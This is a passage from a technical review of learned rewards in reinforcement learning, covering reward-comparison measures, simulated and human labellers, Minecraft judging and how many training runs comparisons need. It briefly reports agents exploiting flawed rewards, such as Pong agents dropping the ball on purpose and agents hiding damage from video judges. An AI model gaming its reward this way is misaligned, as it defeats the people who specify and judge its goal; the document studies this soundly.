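The rewards with added noise differ from good rewards only on transitions no agent can make, yet EPIC assigns them a large distance from the true reward. EPIC also ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order on Reacher, while DARD ranks them correctly on both tasks.

But DARD doesn't predict how large the difference in performance will be. On Reacher, return falls from 82.3 to 32.8 as the distance increases from 0.050 to 0.064. On Bouncing Balls, a reward at a distance of 0.110 trained better agents than the true reward did. No single cut-off would separate good rewards from bad ones on both tasks.

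DARD works poorly when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps and a reward for being close to the goal. It compares each reward with those of its neighbours, so noise in the reward model can outweigh the small real differences. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, the environment Gleave and colleagues used. DARD also assumes that the environment will keep behaving the same way, whereas EPIC includes impossible transitions so that its result still holds if they become possible.

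### Comparing rankings of behaviour

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares whole stretches of behaviour, called trajectories. It ranks a set of trajectories by their return under the learned reward, ranks them again by their true return, and computes the Kendall correlation between the rankings:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

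Four trajectories form six pairs. If the learned reward swaps two neighbours in the ranking, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, a TAC of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order.

The result depends heavily on which trajectories are in the set. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs, from different stages of training an agent on the true reward. These cover a good range from poor to skilled behaviour. But training on the true reward does not reward an agent for exploiting flaws in the learned one, so these trajectories may contain few examples of the exploits that would make an agent trained on the learned reward perform badly.

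Kharyal and colleagues measured TAC for R4 and its competitors and found that R4's rewards generally agreed better with the true reward. That fits the higher final returns of R4's agents on most of the tasks. But those agents trained while their rewards were still being learned, so their returns don't show how well new agents would learn from the final rewards.

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to tell a good reward from a mediocre one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), published in 2026, ranks a series of policies instead:

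1. Collect pairs of trajectories from the same starting states, one by an expert and one by a worse policy.
2. Estimate from the expert's trajectories how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
3. Train a policy to copy the worse trajectories. Then improve it in small steps by making actions with better estimates more likely, until it behaves like the expert. If the estimates are exact, the true score rises at every step.
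4. Run the resulting policies in the environment and rank them by their returns under the learned reward.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were made, and average it over the starting states.

For K policies without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where d_k is the difference between policy k's positions in the two rankings. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9 and reversing the whole order gives −1.

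PPAC works without the true reward or an agent trained on the learned one, but it does use environment steps. A HalfCheetah test with 20 policies and 50 starting states takes at least 1,000 episodes, or a million steps if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The same episodes can be scored with any number of candidate rewards, so comparing more rewards takes fewer environment steps per reward.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. They built four rewards that were derived from the true reward or were variations of it, and a fifth with no useful information.

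| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped true reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguishes rewards that TAC does not. However, the TAC scores here come from only expert and medium-quality trajectories, and a reward can rank every expert trajectory above every medium one even if it includes an unwanted bonus. A set with many skill levels, like the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, would be a fairer test.

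The useless rewards scored near −1, which is odd because a reward without information should score near 0. In DoorKey, this is probably because a positive constant reward gives higher returns to longer episodes, and worse policies take longer to reach the goal. Null-reward controls can reveal this kind of leak. Episode length wouldn't explain the HalfCheetah result if all episodes there have the same length.

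More importantly, the researchers decided in advance which rewards were better and didn't train agents on them to check, so PPAC's ability to predict trained performance is still untested. A small bonus for a second goal might not change the best policy, in which case the score of 0.64 would wrongly indicate a problem with the reward. Wang and colleagues also caution that estimates from few trajectories can put the policies in the wrong order, and that a high score is evidence for the reward only in situations that the trajectories cover.

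### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

All four measures test whether a reward favours the right behaviour, not how quickly an agent can learn from it. To learn quickly, the agent also needs a reward that distinguishes between the things it currently does.

Suppose an agent chooses among possible outputs, such as answers to a question, and has one adjustable number θ_y for each output y. It picks y with a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). The effect of a small change in θ_y on the expected reward is

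$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the agent's current outputs. If all the outputs it is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, every one of these values is close to zero and the agent barely changes. In general, the length of the gradient, the list of all these values, can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward over the agent's current outputs.

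Suppose an agent gives four answers equally often, and their true values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Model A rates them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Model B rates them 0.3, 0, 0.7 and 1, reversing the order of the two worst answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TAC | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.0056 | 0.19 |
| Initial speed of improvement in the true score (A = 1) | 1 | 28 |

The agent learns 28 times as fast at first with the less accurate model, but the order may reverse later. If the agent keeps both poor answers, model B will give the wrong one a higher reward. In a larger problem, this kind of error could lead to over-optimisation.

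In this example, multiplying model A's ratings by 33 fixes the problem. Many training methods rescale rewards automatically, as GRPO does within each group of answers. But a single overall rescaling doesn't help if the reward varies widely across all possible outputs and is almost flat across those the agent produces now. Rescaling within each group enlarges the small differences, but also any noise in them.

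Agents can learn slowly even from the true reward, as they do in the corridor. The true reward and its shaped version both have an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward, but the shaped version is easier to learn from. In the Bouncing Balls experiment by Wulfe and colleagues, where both distances were exactly 0, agents had an average return of 9.6 when trained on the true reward and 12.0 when trained on the shaped version. Shaping brought no gain on Reacher, where the true reward already included a penalty for being far from the target.

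EPIC and DARD deliberately remove shaping, so they can't detect differences in shaping between rewards. Even a measure that kept shaping would have to account for which agent will learn from the reward. The spread of rewards an agent receives depends on its current behavior, so one agent can learn quickly from a frozen reward while another learns slowly from the same one.

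## What do results with real people show, and what if there is no true reward?

Most label counts in this literature come from experiments with simulated teachers, because they answer instantly and cost nothing. Real people make random mistakes, so each label is less informative and the reward model needs more of them. People may also consistently want something other than what the benchmark rewards, in which case extra labels only make the reward model fit that other goal more closely. Some tasks have no true reward, so people must also judge the finished agent.

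### Teachers that make mistakes by design

In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues built their imperfect teachers from one formula. The teacher prefers clip i to clip j with probability

$$P[\sigma^i\succ\sigma^j]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)}$$

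where r is the true reward and H is the clip's length. A larger β makes the choices more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives less weight to the start of the clip. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in a single respect:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random by the formula with β = 1, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
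| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the case |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so it mainly judges the end of the clip |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips' rewards are close |

The Myopic teacher puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip and 7% on the first 25. The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 600 points in 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip is worth 30 points, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3 points.

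Over ten runs per setting, the two teachers that give wrong answers, Stoc and Mistake, often led to poor performance. Skipped and tied answers did little harm, and on the quadruped they worked better than the Oracle's answers. This may be because the Oracle must choose one clip even when the two are almost equal, and its label is then the same as it would be for a large difference.

A short calculation shows why mistakes are costly. Suppose the better clip of a close pair wins slightly more than half the time. If a fraction ε of the answers flip at random, its lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, but the answers scatter about as much as before. To detect the lead, the reward model needs about

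$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many for a mistake rate of 10%, 2.8 for 20%, 6.3 for 30% and 25 for 40%.

Mistakes also compress the learned reward. A teacher that errs 10% of the time picks the better clip at most 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 90% into a reward difference of log 9, or 2.2, whether the true difference is 5 or 50. Lee and colleagues softened each label from 1 to 0.95 to correct for mistakes, but this helped only marginally with the Mistake teacher and 500 labels on the walker.

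### Mistakes that depend on the clips

People are unlikely to make mistakes equally often on every pair of clips. They may confuse two clips that look alike, or miss a small object that matters. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares mistakes that are equally likely on every pair with several kinds that depend on the clips. Its main learning method, RIME, tries to find wrong labels by checking which ones strongly contradict the reward model's predictions.

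The table shows three kinds of mistake. "Similar" means that the teacher errs on clips whose states and actions are close together. In "similar and uncertain", the mistakes also tend to fall on pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Scores are average returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | Mistakes | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
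| Walker | Uniform | 848 ± 99 | 633 ± 153 | 363 ± 177 | 120 ± 104 |
| | Similar | 777 ± 139 | 658 ± 147 | 517 ± 228 | 360 ± 166 |
| | Similar and uncertain | 762 ± 134 | 660 ± 139 | 369 ± 169 | 170 ± 170 |
| Cheetah | Uniform | 652 ± 84 | 555 ± 79 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 |
| | Similar | 585 ± 81 | 568 ± 64 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 |
| | Similar and uncertain | 562 ± 89 | 508 ± 124 | 295 ± 132 | 0 ± 0 |
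| Quadruped | Uniform | 575 ± 270 | 328 ± 168 | 313 ± 194 | 102 ± 25 |
| | Similar | 443 ± 134 | 278 ± 133 | 214 ± 135 | 89 ± 53 |
| | Similar and uncertain | 326 ± 179 | 231 ± 94 | 156 ± 129 | 91 ± 46 |

Returns in every row fall steeply as the mistake rate rises. The differences between kinds of mistake are much less certain. Li and colleagues report that at a 10% rate, their clip-dependent mistakes did more harm than uniform ones in 83% of comparisons, but that figure counts small and large differences equally. On the quadruped, the standard deviation under uniform mistakes is almost half the average. The difference is clearest on the cheetah at a 40% rate, where the agent still reaches a return of 309 with uniform mistakes but learns nothing when the mistakes fall on similar, uncertain pairs. This matters for methods such as PEBBLE, which send the teacher the pairs that the reward model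 is unsure about.

A teacher's mistake rate alone can also make it look worse than it is. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the teacher for a pole-balancing task. It chose the wrong image 46% of the time, which is close to guessing, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform mistakes at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on images that looked alike, where the wrong choice hardly changes the reward. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, the same model was wrong equally often and the agent failed.

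All of these teachers are programs. The experiments show which mistakes would hurt, but not which ones people make.

### Human labels in 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with human labels and with simulated ones. The human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did better. At the low end, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 simulated ones. In the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones, so 5,500 human labels were about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones.

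By the formula above, a random error rate of 15% would by itself halve the value of the labels, and a rate of 11% would reduce it by 40%. Christiano and colleagues mention two other possible causes. Contractors labelling the same run may have disagreed with one another, and they worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of the agent's training. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

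These efficiency figures are rough because each comes from a single run with human labels. Also, one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The contractors who labelled the other tasks didn't know the environments or the algorithm.

The 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues separate the effects of random mistakes from those of disagreement about the goal. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on simulated labels in most games, better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to the simulated labels at similar rates, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure there, but they can't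 explain the worse results in Breakout or Pong.

In those two games, the people wanted something different from the game's score. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball on purpose, which restarted play with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's scoring did not penalize, and the agent became passive.

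The labellers also tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere. This created "reward pits", places where the agent repeats a useless movement, although Ibarz and colleagues had expected such help to be an advantage of human labels in games that are hard to explore. The cause is probably the same as in the five-square corridor, where a careless bonus made pacing back and forth earn more reward than arriving. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but these alone didn't prevent the problem.

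When people supply the labels, a low game score can therefore mean either that the reward model learned badly or that it correctly learned a goal the game doesn't measure. For example, an agent that avoids death in Montezuma's Revenge may be doing what its labellers asked.

### Larger and more recent human studies

One way to reduce such disagreement is to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested two rules on which reward models are commonly based. Under "partial return", a person prefers the clip that collects more reward. Under "regret", the person prefers the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every step until it arrives. A clip of it driving towards the address and one of it driving away collect the same reward, so they are equal under partial return, but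 the first is better under regret.

The experimenters trained a separate group of people to follow each rule and compared these groups with a control group. Each person labelled 50 pairs. When the reward model assumed regret, labels from the group trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's labels did. Training people to follow partial return, the rule behind the Bradley-Terry loss in most of the experiments above, gave comparatively poor results. This may be because people naturally judge where a clip is heading, which would also explain the attempts at shaping in 2018.

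*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of teacher on several tasks. Its method, VOTP, learns from recordings and takes no new environment steps. Four people with no background in robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks, and an earlier study supplied the human labels for the walking and hopping robots. The scores are averages over five runs.

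| Recordings | Simulated teacher | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
| Walker, medium replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |
| Open door | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 |
| Open drawer | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 |
| Slide plate | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 |
| Sweep into hole | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

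The average loss is only three points, and most of it comes from the walker. (The simulated results for the last two tasks are identical to the decimal, which may be a copying error.) But a small loss doesn't necessarily mean the human labels were good. On similar Hopper recordings, Shin and colleagues found that agents trained on a null reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. If that also holds for VOTP, any teacher would appear to match the simulated one on the Hopper row. The walker's drop from 108 to 91 is more informative because it shows that the labels affected the result.

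Collecting labels from many people adds another difficulty. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which released large sets of crowdsourced labels for reuse, warns that the number of annotators and the details of the set-up can change final performance significantly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) ran all its main experiments with a simulated teacher, then tested its method on crowdsourced labels. It warns that such labels may mix several distinct preferences, which are hard for its algorithms to capture. For example, if half the labellers prefer a fast gait and half a smooth one, a single Bradley-Terry reward averages their preferences, and the resulting gait may suit neither group.

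"Human labels" can also refer to very different procedures. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total true reward shown on screen as a guide for unclear cases. The paper reports that in comparisons of this kind most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total, so they weren't just copying the number. But a person who consults the true reward on close pairs is using information that wouldn't exist on a task without one. A cleaner test would hide the totals from half the volunteers.

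### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give. Half-Cheetah learned from 800 labels to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 labels and 4 million frames of play to stay level with other cars for much of an episode, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

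The researchers gave these labels themselves, and the evidence is a set of videos. The videos are good evidence that the method can teach a backflip, because a robot trained on a zero or random reward would be very unlikely to do one flip after another and land upright each time. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable the method is. To estimate that, the researchers would have needed to train several agents and measure what percentage of attempts ended in an upright landing.

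Without a true reward, researchers can still measure how often the reward model predicts human answers that it wasn't fitted to. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures that researchers use in human-robot interaction in *Do we use the Right Measure?* and identified this type as suitable for studies with real users. But they call it indirect, and its value depends on which comparisons the test contains.

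They also showed that measures for simulated users can mislead. In one example, the user penalizes a robot's path for length and jerkiness, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to the true weights. The best path scores −5.84, while the first estimate leads to a path that scores −5.92 and the second to one that scores −6.36. With a different destination, the order reverses, and the first estimate's path scores −3.56 while the second's matches the best score of −3.39. So even when a simulated user gives researchers a true reward to compare against, a good result on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the next.

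### Minecraft agents with human judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions replaced the missing true reward with a tournament. Teams built agents for four Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score with code: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and put a pair of animals in it, and build a house that matches its village. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the judging:

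1. The organisers run every agent in test worlds it hasn't seen and record videos.
2. In a match, a paid judge reads the task description, watches two agents attempt the same task in the same world, and picks the better one.
3. A rating system called TrueSkill turns thousands of these results into a score for each agent on each task.
4. The organisers rescale the scores so that one task can't dominate, then average them over the four tasks.

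TrueSkill, like Elo, estimates skill from wins and losses, but it also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Ignoring draws, it gives agent A a chance of beating agent B of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{2b^2+s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here m is an agent's estimated skill, s is the uncertainty of that estimate, b is how much an agent's performance varies from match to match, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in skill equals the square root in the denominator, A wins 84% of the time. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers proposed choosing the most informative matches and continuing until the ranking was reasonably stable.

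In 2021, the top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, compared with −0.21 for a baseline that only imitated human play. The differences among the three are weak evidence of which was best, because the winner, KAIROS, came first on the strength of a 2.81 on the waterfall task and averaged about zero on the others. The organisers also retrained the leading agents, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, and confirmed that they behaved like the originals.

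The result weakly supports learned rewards. KAIROS combined hand-written rules with imitation and an image classifier. The second team used inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent's value estimates implicitly contain a reward learned from demonstrations. The third, NotYourRL, used the 2018 method of Ibarz and colleagues but had no time to collect human labels. Instead, a program ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones.

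NotYourRL's reward model predicted more than 80% of these automatic labels correctly on all four tasks. Training an agent on the reward model still brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted one trained only by imitation. The model may have learned to recognise human play without learning what makes a good waterfall, since its accuracy on these labels could be high either way. As Shah and colleagues suggest, real human labels would probably have helped.

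For the 2022 competition, the organisers added two human players and an agent that acts at random. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published the results, which rest on 3,049 comparisons by 65 paid judges:

| Player | Normalised TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Second human player | 2.43 |
| First human player | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winning team) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 |
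| Imitation baseline | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

The best agent's score was 57% of the way from the random agent's to the average human player's. The scores reflect only how often judges preferred one player to another, not how much of the task each completed, and they would shift if other agents had taken part. Both human players were experts who co-wrote the paper, so an ordinary player might have scored lower.

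Again, the winning agent didn't use a learned reward. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), by the second-placed team, reports that the winner, GoUp, combined object detection with scripts based on human knowledge of the tasks. The second-placed agent searched recorded human play for similar situations and copied the actions. After two years of competition, Milani and colleagues concluded that no agent had reached human performance.

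More recent successes in Minecraft don't overturn that conclusion. Dreamer 4 collects diamonds, which the game records, but the game has no measure of whether a house suits its village. Researchers can test a newer agent on that task by comparing its videos with the published ones from 2022, without repeating the whole tournament.

Judging this way is slow. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, because the judges watched long videos, explained their choices in writing and answered further questions. At the labelling speed that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, people could have compared the same number of short clips in about four hours.

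### Robots on a real bench

People can usually see whether a real robot's attempt succeeded, even when no program can detect this. In the RoboReward experiments, training a robot arm with a vision-language model's ratings made it succeed much more often, though not as often as training it with a person's success labels.

In those experiments, the arm also practised with ratings from another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which provides a control. This practice barely improved its performance on the toy-monkey task, so the quality of the reward must account for most of RoboReward's gain there. On the drawer task, practice with Gemini's weaker reward produced half of RoboReward's gain.

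Comparing the trained arm with its starting policy shows that practice helped, but not that it was the best use of the time. The obvious alternative is to collect more demonstrations and imitate them. If an attempt takes 30 seconds, two hours of robot time is enough for 240 demonstrations. A fair comparison would give the imitation agent those extra demonstrations.

This matters even more for systems such as HIL-SERL, in which people also demonstrate the task and correct the robot during practice. Training a second policy to imitate the same demonstrations and corrections, with no reward, would show how much the success classifier contributed.

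The reward model shouldn't be used to judge whether the trained robot succeeds. If the model mislabels 5% of failures as successes before the robot is trained, it may mislabel a much larger share afterwards, because training reinforces any behaviour the model labels a success. An error rate measured on earlier recordings would then be too low for the trained robot.

### Who should judge, and what should they know?

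Human judges can also favour one agent without meaning to. Suppose two robots each clearly succeed in 10 of 20 attempts and have 5 borderline ones, such as a toy that lands half on its target. A judge who hopes the new method works might count the borderline attempts as successes for the robot that uses it but not for the other. The scores would then be 75% and 50%, the same gap as between human labels and RoboReward on the monkey task. Hiding from the judge which agent produced each attempt, called blinding, prevents this. A written definition of success reduces borderline cases, but it can also change the score, as with the insertions in the Res-HIL study that counted only if the right edge went in first.

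Blinding works less well when behaviour reveals which player is the agent. A BASALT judge may recognise a human player from the way the camera moves. Milani and colleagues asked a separate question about which player seemed more human-like, which let judges record that impression apart from their verdict on the task.

Testing every agent on the same fixed list of situations also keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for differences in skill. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time from easy starting positions and 10% from hard ones. Over 10 attempts of each kind, it will average 50%. Over 14 easy attempts and 6 hard ones, the same robot will average 66%. BASALT avoids this error by showing both agents in the same world, and Milani and colleagues specify which test worlds later researchers should use.

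Judges should also be different people from the labellers if the claim is that the agent does the task well by common standards. The people who labelled Pong in 2018 valued hitting the ball and might well have been satisfied with an agent that did so. Only the game's score revealed the problem. On a task without a score, independent judges have to find such problems. If the aim is to satisfy one person's taste, that person should be the judge, but should still compare new behaviour without knowing which agent produced it.

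Even independent judges can reward the wrong thing. The BASALT proposal accepts that teams will optimise for what the judges prefer, because in a competition that preference defines success. It adds that for real applications, someone would have to check that the judges' choices correspond to real value. In the house-building task, for example, an agent can damage parts of the village that its video doesn't show. Judges who see only the video would miss the damage, but a check of the saved world could find it.

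## How many runs and which statistics does a comparison need?

One method can outscore another by chance. Training uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, choose exploratory actions and often vary the environment. The random seed determines these numbers, and runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores.

Small differences early in training grow because an agent collects its own data. An agent that happens to stumble forward learns from that experience and collects more of it, while one that keeps falling learns mostly about falling. Runs can also settle into different behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, with a learning curve that rises as if the agent were learning to swim.

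Fixing the seed doesn't make a result repeatable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran one Atari algorithm twice with each of 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. They attribute this to graphics processors, which don't always carry out a calculation the same way twice.

### What five runs can show

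Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. A t-test on the two learning curves gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference, although only the seeds differed. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported the same problem and noted that several known codebases include code to search for the best seed.

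The experiment shows that such a gap can occur, but not that it is common. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that compares the observed split with every possible one can't give a p-value below about 0.008. The published p-value is smaller, probably because the test used whole learning curves, whose neighbouring points aren't independent.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies power analysis, which works out how many runs a comparison needs to detect a difference of a given size. If both methods' scores have a standard deviation of σ and their true averages differ by δ, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level takes about

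$$n\approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. With a standard deviation of 100 points, a difference of 100 points takes 16 runs per method and a difference of 50 takes 64. Five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations.

The spread of returns between runs varies greatly across algorithms and tasks, so no single number of runs suits every comparison. Henderson and colleagues estimated an average return of 5,037 from five runs of the DDPG algorithm on HalfCheetah, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. Five runs of TRPO on Hopper gave an average of 2,965, with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076.

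### Combining scores from several tasks

Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times each on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps per game. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what papers with fewer runs might have reported. Most papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs and compared median scores across games. With the median, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

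"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the mean and median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the normalised scores from all runs on all tasks after the lowest and highest quarters are discarded. Extreme scores on one game can't dominate it as they can the ordinary mean. It also uses more of the data than the median, which would stay the same if scores on nearly half the games fell to zero, and so it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

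To show the uncertainty, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task separately, draw as many scores as there are runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the resulting set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game because they pooled 26 games. Intervals for the average score on a single game often needed 20 to 30 runs to be reliable. Many experiments with learned rewards use about six tasks and five runs per task, which gives 30 scores, compared with 130 from five runs on each of the 26 Atari 100k games. The finding that a handful of runs can be enough therefore may not apply to these experiments.

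Agarwal and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for comparisons with five runs, but one can estimate it for normally distributed scores. If two methods are equally good and each has five runs on one task, a t-test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. A 95% bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero about 12% of the time, because resampling five scores understates how much they vary. Choosing the method with the higher average, without a test, always produces a false winner. If a paper tests six tasks separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%.

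The third tool is the performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each threshold τ. With M tasks, N runs per task and scores x_{m,n}, it is

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau]$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Profiles are especially useful for learned rewards, which may work well in most runs and fail completely in a few. Suppose eight runs have normalised scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90:

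| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 |
| Median | 0.83 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.83 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.08 |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 75% |

The interquartile mean discards both failures. A developer who will train and use a single agent may care more about the one-in-four chance of failure than about the typical score. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest quarter as an additional measure of progress on the hardest tasks, and it would also reveal these failures.

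The DeepMind Control Suite is the source of many of the walker and cheetah tasks above. In a reanalysis of published results on six of its tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of outscoring the older one on a randomly chosen game.

### Learned rewards add a second source of variation

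A hand-written reward is the same in every run, but a learned reward depends partly on chance, through the reward model's initial weights and the clips that the teacher happens to see. Two agents trained on the same frozen learned reward are both affected by its faults, so their results aren't independent evidence about the method that produced the reward.

Suppose researchers learn m rewards and train k agents on each. Let σ_R be the standard deviation in score that comes from differences between rewards, and σ_π the standard deviation between agents that share a reward. The variance of the overall average is then

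$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{mk}$$

Training more agents per reward shrinks only the second term. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, for 50 trained agents when both standard deviations are 100 points. The last column assumes that each reward uses 1,400 labels and that a person gives 1,000 labels an hour.

| Rewards × agents per reward | Standard error | Hours of labelling |
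|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 101 | 1.4 |
| 5 × 10 | 47 | 7 |
| 10 × 5 | 35 | 14 |
| 50 × 1 | 20 | 70 |

Treating the 50 agents in the 5 × 10 design as independent gives a standard error of about 19, less than half the true value. A bootstrap that resamples agents one by one has the same problem. It should instead resample the rewards first, then the agents within each sampled reward.

For a fixed number of agents, training one agent per reward gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether a poor result comes from the reward or from the agent's training. Separating the two requires more than one agent per reward (k > 1), as in the 10 × 5 design that McKinney and colleagues used, with ten rewards and five agents trained on each. Suppose the scores of agents with the same reward have a standard deviation of 100, and the ten group averages have a standard deviation of 110. Chance differences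 between agents account for 100²/5, or 2,000, of the variance between group averages, which is 110², or 12,100. The remaining 10,100 estimates σ_R², the variance due to the rewards, so σ_R is about 100.

When rewards are expensive, the cheapest design for a given precision has about

$$k=\frac{\sigma_\pi}{\sigma_R}\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_\pi}}$$

agents per reward, where c_R is the cost of learning a reward and c_π the cost of training an agent. If the two standard deviations are equal and a reward costs nine times as much as an agent, k is 3.

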